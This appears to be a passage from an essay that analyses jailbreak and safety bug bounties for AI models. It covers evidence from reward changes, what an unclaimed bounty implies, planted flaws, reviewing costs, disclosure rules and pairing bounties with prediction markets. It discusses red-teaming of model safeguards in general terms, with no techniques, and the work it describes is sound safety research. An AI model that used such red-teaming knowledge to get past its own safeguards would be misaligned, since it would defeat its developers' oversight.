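The best data on whether higher rewards produce more evidence come from ordinary software. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for security flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the six months after the change with the eighteen months before it. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7. Two Google programmes whose rewards hadn't changed had no significant increase, which makes it more likely that the higher rewards caused the rise.

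Each additional serious bug cost Google more than the average payment. Before the company raised its payments, it received 9.9 serious bugs a month and paid about $2,290 for each. Afterwards it received 15.3 and paid about $7,560 for each. Its monthly spending on serious bugs rose by about $93,000 for 5.5 more of them, or roughly $17,000 per additional bug. Much of the extra money went to bugs that researchers would have reported at the old price.

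The number of newcomers hardly changed. The increase came from experienced researchers who switched to more valuable targets and from a few very productive newcomers. Counting participants would have missed most of the change in how hard people searched.

### What silence shows

OpenAI's six rewards could mean that its products are robust, which the forum post calls the most likely explanation. They could also mean that few people are looking, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly. An unclaimed bounty has the same possible explanations.

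Picture a hundred models, thirty of which have a certain flaw. If the search would find the flaw 60% of the time, it exposes 18 models. That leaves 82 unclaimed bounties, 12 of them on flawed models, so silence lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 15%. If the search would find the flaw only 10% of the time, it exposes three models. The other 27 flawed ones are among 97 unclaimed bounties, and the chance is still about 28%. In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *s* is the chance that the search would find an existing flaw,

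probability after silence = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

A sponsor who has no idea which of the two searches took place, and gives them equal odds, should settle on about 22%.

Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, give a formula for *s*. If a sponsor invites *n* people, each decides to search with probability *F*, and each searcher finds the flaw with probability *q*, then

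*s* = 1 − (1 − *qF*)^*n*

The table applies this to thirty invited people, each of whom has a 10% chance of finding the flaw if they search.

| Average number who search | Chance that they would find the flaw | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28% |
| 9 | 60% | 15% |
| 30 | 96% | 2% |

An announcement that thirty experts had access and none claimed the reward is consistent with every row of the table. The formula also assumes that searchers work independently, but thirty people who all try the same well-known methods may find no more than two or three would.

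The size of a reward is a poor guide to how much effort people put into searching for a flaw. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) discusses Stuart Schechter's proposal to treat an unclaimed reward as a lower bound on the cost of breaking a product. On this reasoning, if nobody claims $50,000, finding a flaw must cost more than that. But searchers have to do the work before they know whether there is anything to find. If there is a 30% chance that a flaw exists, and a 10% chance of finding it if it does, a lone searcher expects to earn $1,500. If nine people search and only one can be paid, each expects about $1,020. At $100 an hour, the $50,000 reward therefore justifies perhaps ten hours of work per person.

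Interest in a bounty also fades over time. Gersbach and colleagues cite evidence that the chance of a discovery falls in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since the bounty opened. By the twelfth month, the chance is about 37% of what it was in the first, so a second year without discoveries is weaker evidence that there is nothing to find than a first year without them.

Sponsors therefore need to measure how well searchers find flaws. Gersbach and colleagues suggest planting flaws and paying for those too. If searchers find three out of five planted flaws, 60% is a reasonable first guess at their chance of finding a real flaw of similar difficulty. Before the search starts, the sponsor can publish a sealed cryptographic record of the planted flaws so it can later prove which ones it planted.

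Planted flaws can also attract searchers, because they offer a prize even if the product is sound. In one of Gersbach and colleagues' examples, with two potential searchers and a small budget, this raises the sponsor's expected net benefit by about a quarter. But this use conflicts with testing how well people search. An easy-to-find flaw attracts people most cheaply, but finding it is little evidence about whether anyone would have found a hard one. It is also difficult to know how hard a planted flaw in an AI system is to find compared with an unknown real one.

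Another method is to estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between separate searches, as ecologists do with fish in a lake. Suppose two teams work independently and each finds ten flaws. If five are the same, each team seems to be finding about half of the flaws, which suggests a total of about 20. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. Both estimates are probably too low, because the flaws that both teams find are likely to be the easy ones.

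### What a bounty measures badly

A claimed bounty shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Two models may each have one known jailbreak, even though one took a participant an afternoon to find and the other took a year. To estimate how often ordinary users will encounter failures, the developer needs a random sample of their conversations. If 300 randomly chosen conversations contained no failures, for example, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%.

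Bounties for failures also attract only evidence that a model fails. Someone who searches for 200 hours and finds nothing has learned something useful about the model, but has nothing to submit. The sponsor hears only from the people who succeeded and has to guess how many others tried.

The rules can also hide rarer failures. OpenAI's broader safety bounty requires that a problem occur at least half the time, which the forum post criticises because an attacker may need to succeed only once. The rule saves reviewers work, though. If a flaw works half the time, five attempts will reveal it 97% of the time. If it works one time in twenty, a reviewer needs about 68 attempts for the same confidence, though an attacker can make that many too.

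### Who checks, who gets in and who gets paid

Checking submissions can cost more than the rewards. Gersbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which fewer than a quarter of submissions to major bounty platforms were valid. If each review costs $200 and one report in four is valid, the sponsor spends $800 on checking for each valid report. That is more than three times OpenAI's recent average safety reward. If only one report in twenty is valid, the checking cost rises to $4,000 per valid report.

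AI has made this worse because plausible reports now take almost no effort to write. After a flood of AI-generated reports, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google froze one of its programmes after a similar flood (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). Ozment discusses two of Schechter's remedies, charging testers the cost of processing a report and requiring a working demonstration with each one. A small fee seems reasonable if the sponsor refunds it for honest reports that fall just short, since otherwise it would drive away people with little money.

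It also matters who judges the submissions. Anthropic does so at its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI decides whether to pay for partial successes. A researcher who expects only a 50% chance of being paid for a valid finding will value a $35,000 bounty at $17,500. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because reading the rules strictly saves them money and makes their products look safer. Schechter proposed that a trusted third party check the reports, rank their severity and make sure the producer pays. An outsider would know the product less well, but a fixed set of questions and a frozen copy of the model would make checking much easier. The outsider would still need biological expertise to judge whether dangerous answers were accurate.

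Paying only the first person to report a flaw avoids paying for duplicated research, but it leads to rushed reports and discourages people who expect to come second. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 reserved the full prize for the first success, whereas Anthropic pays for each new jailbreak. A sponsor who pays nothing for duplicates may stop hearing about them, and so lose information about how often researchers find the same flaw. That information alone could make a small payment for an independent rediscovery worthwhile, if the sponsor can tell it from a copy.

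Private access keeps dangerous material away from the public but reduces the number of searchers. Anthropic and OpenAI both select applicants and make them sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic also gives participants free access to a special version of the model for testing, which would let it count how many people searched and how many attempts they made. Readers need those counts to interpret a lack of reported findings.

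Participants in Anthropic's bounty may say they took part, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. Some secrecy is sensible. METR likewise asked authors to keep tasks off the public web, because a model trained on the answers can't be tested fairly. But a developer can keep the methods secret and still publish the number of searchers, their hours, the number of valid reports and the reasons for rejecting others. The forum post asks for examples of accepted and rejected reports, which would also help researchers avoid work that doesn't qualify.

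Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have broadly welcomed the companies' bounties. Such government bodies could also run their own bounties or check the results, so the developer would no longer control the rules.

### A bounty and a market on the same test

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of containing a flaw, and a conclusive evaluation next month will show whether it does. A researcher can search now, with a 60% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. A sponsor could open a market on the evaluation's result with *b* at $5,190, or offer a bounty of about $7,770 for finding the flaw. Either option raises the researcher's expected earnings by about $1,400 and costs the sponsor that much on average, provided the market closes before the result comes out.

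| Result of the search | Bounty pays | Market pays, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw | $7,770 | $6,250 |
| Finds nothing, but would have found the flaw 60% of the time | $0 | $330 |
| Finds nothing, but would have found the flaw 10% of the time | $0 | $6 |

The market pays for evidence that a flaw exists and for evidence that it doesn't, and it pays more for a thorough search that finds nothing than for a careless one. However, it produces only a price, and the developer needs to know what the flaw is to fix it, which the bounty reveals. The market also depends on the conclusive evaluation. A sponsor who already has one and can wait a month may find neither the market nor the bounty worth paying for.

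If no evaluation is conclusive, the sponsor could run a market on whether anyone will claim the bounty by a certain date. Rao, Link and colleagues (2018) propose similar contracts in *A Trading Market to Incentivize Secure Software*, for example on whether somebody will find a vulnerability. They note that people who depend on the software could use the contracts as insurance. Financial Cryptography (2006) quotes a comparison of several such schemes, in which contracts on future break-ins had the advantage of being a timely indicator. A market price can change every day, so it can provide information before anyone claims the bounty, when the bounty itself provides none.

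This combination helps most with interpreting an unclaimed bounty. If a flaw has a 30% chance of existing and the search would find it 60% of the time, the chance of a claim is 18%. A price of 3 cents on a contract that pays $1 if someone claims the bounty would suggest that traders expect the search to find an existing flaw only 10% of the time. The sponsor could then raise the reward or admit more people before relying on the result. But traders might instead think the flaw is less likely to exist than the sponsor does, and the price alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A second market on whether anyone will find a planted flaw would help, because traders know that flaw exists.

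The bounty has to be large compared with what a trader could win in the market, or a researcher who finds the flaw might bet that nobody will claim the bounty and then keep quiet. With the price at 18 cents and *b* at $5,190, that bet could earn at most about $1,030, so a $50,000 bounty is easily enough. If the developer decides which claims are valid, its staff shouldn't trade, since they could profit by rejecting a valid claim.

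Bounties can also supply the test questions for an evidence market on a broader matter, such as which of two models makes fewer dangerous mistakes. But when the sponsor wants a single test and can already describe it, a market adds little, and it is simpler to pay someone to run the test and publish the result, whatever it is.
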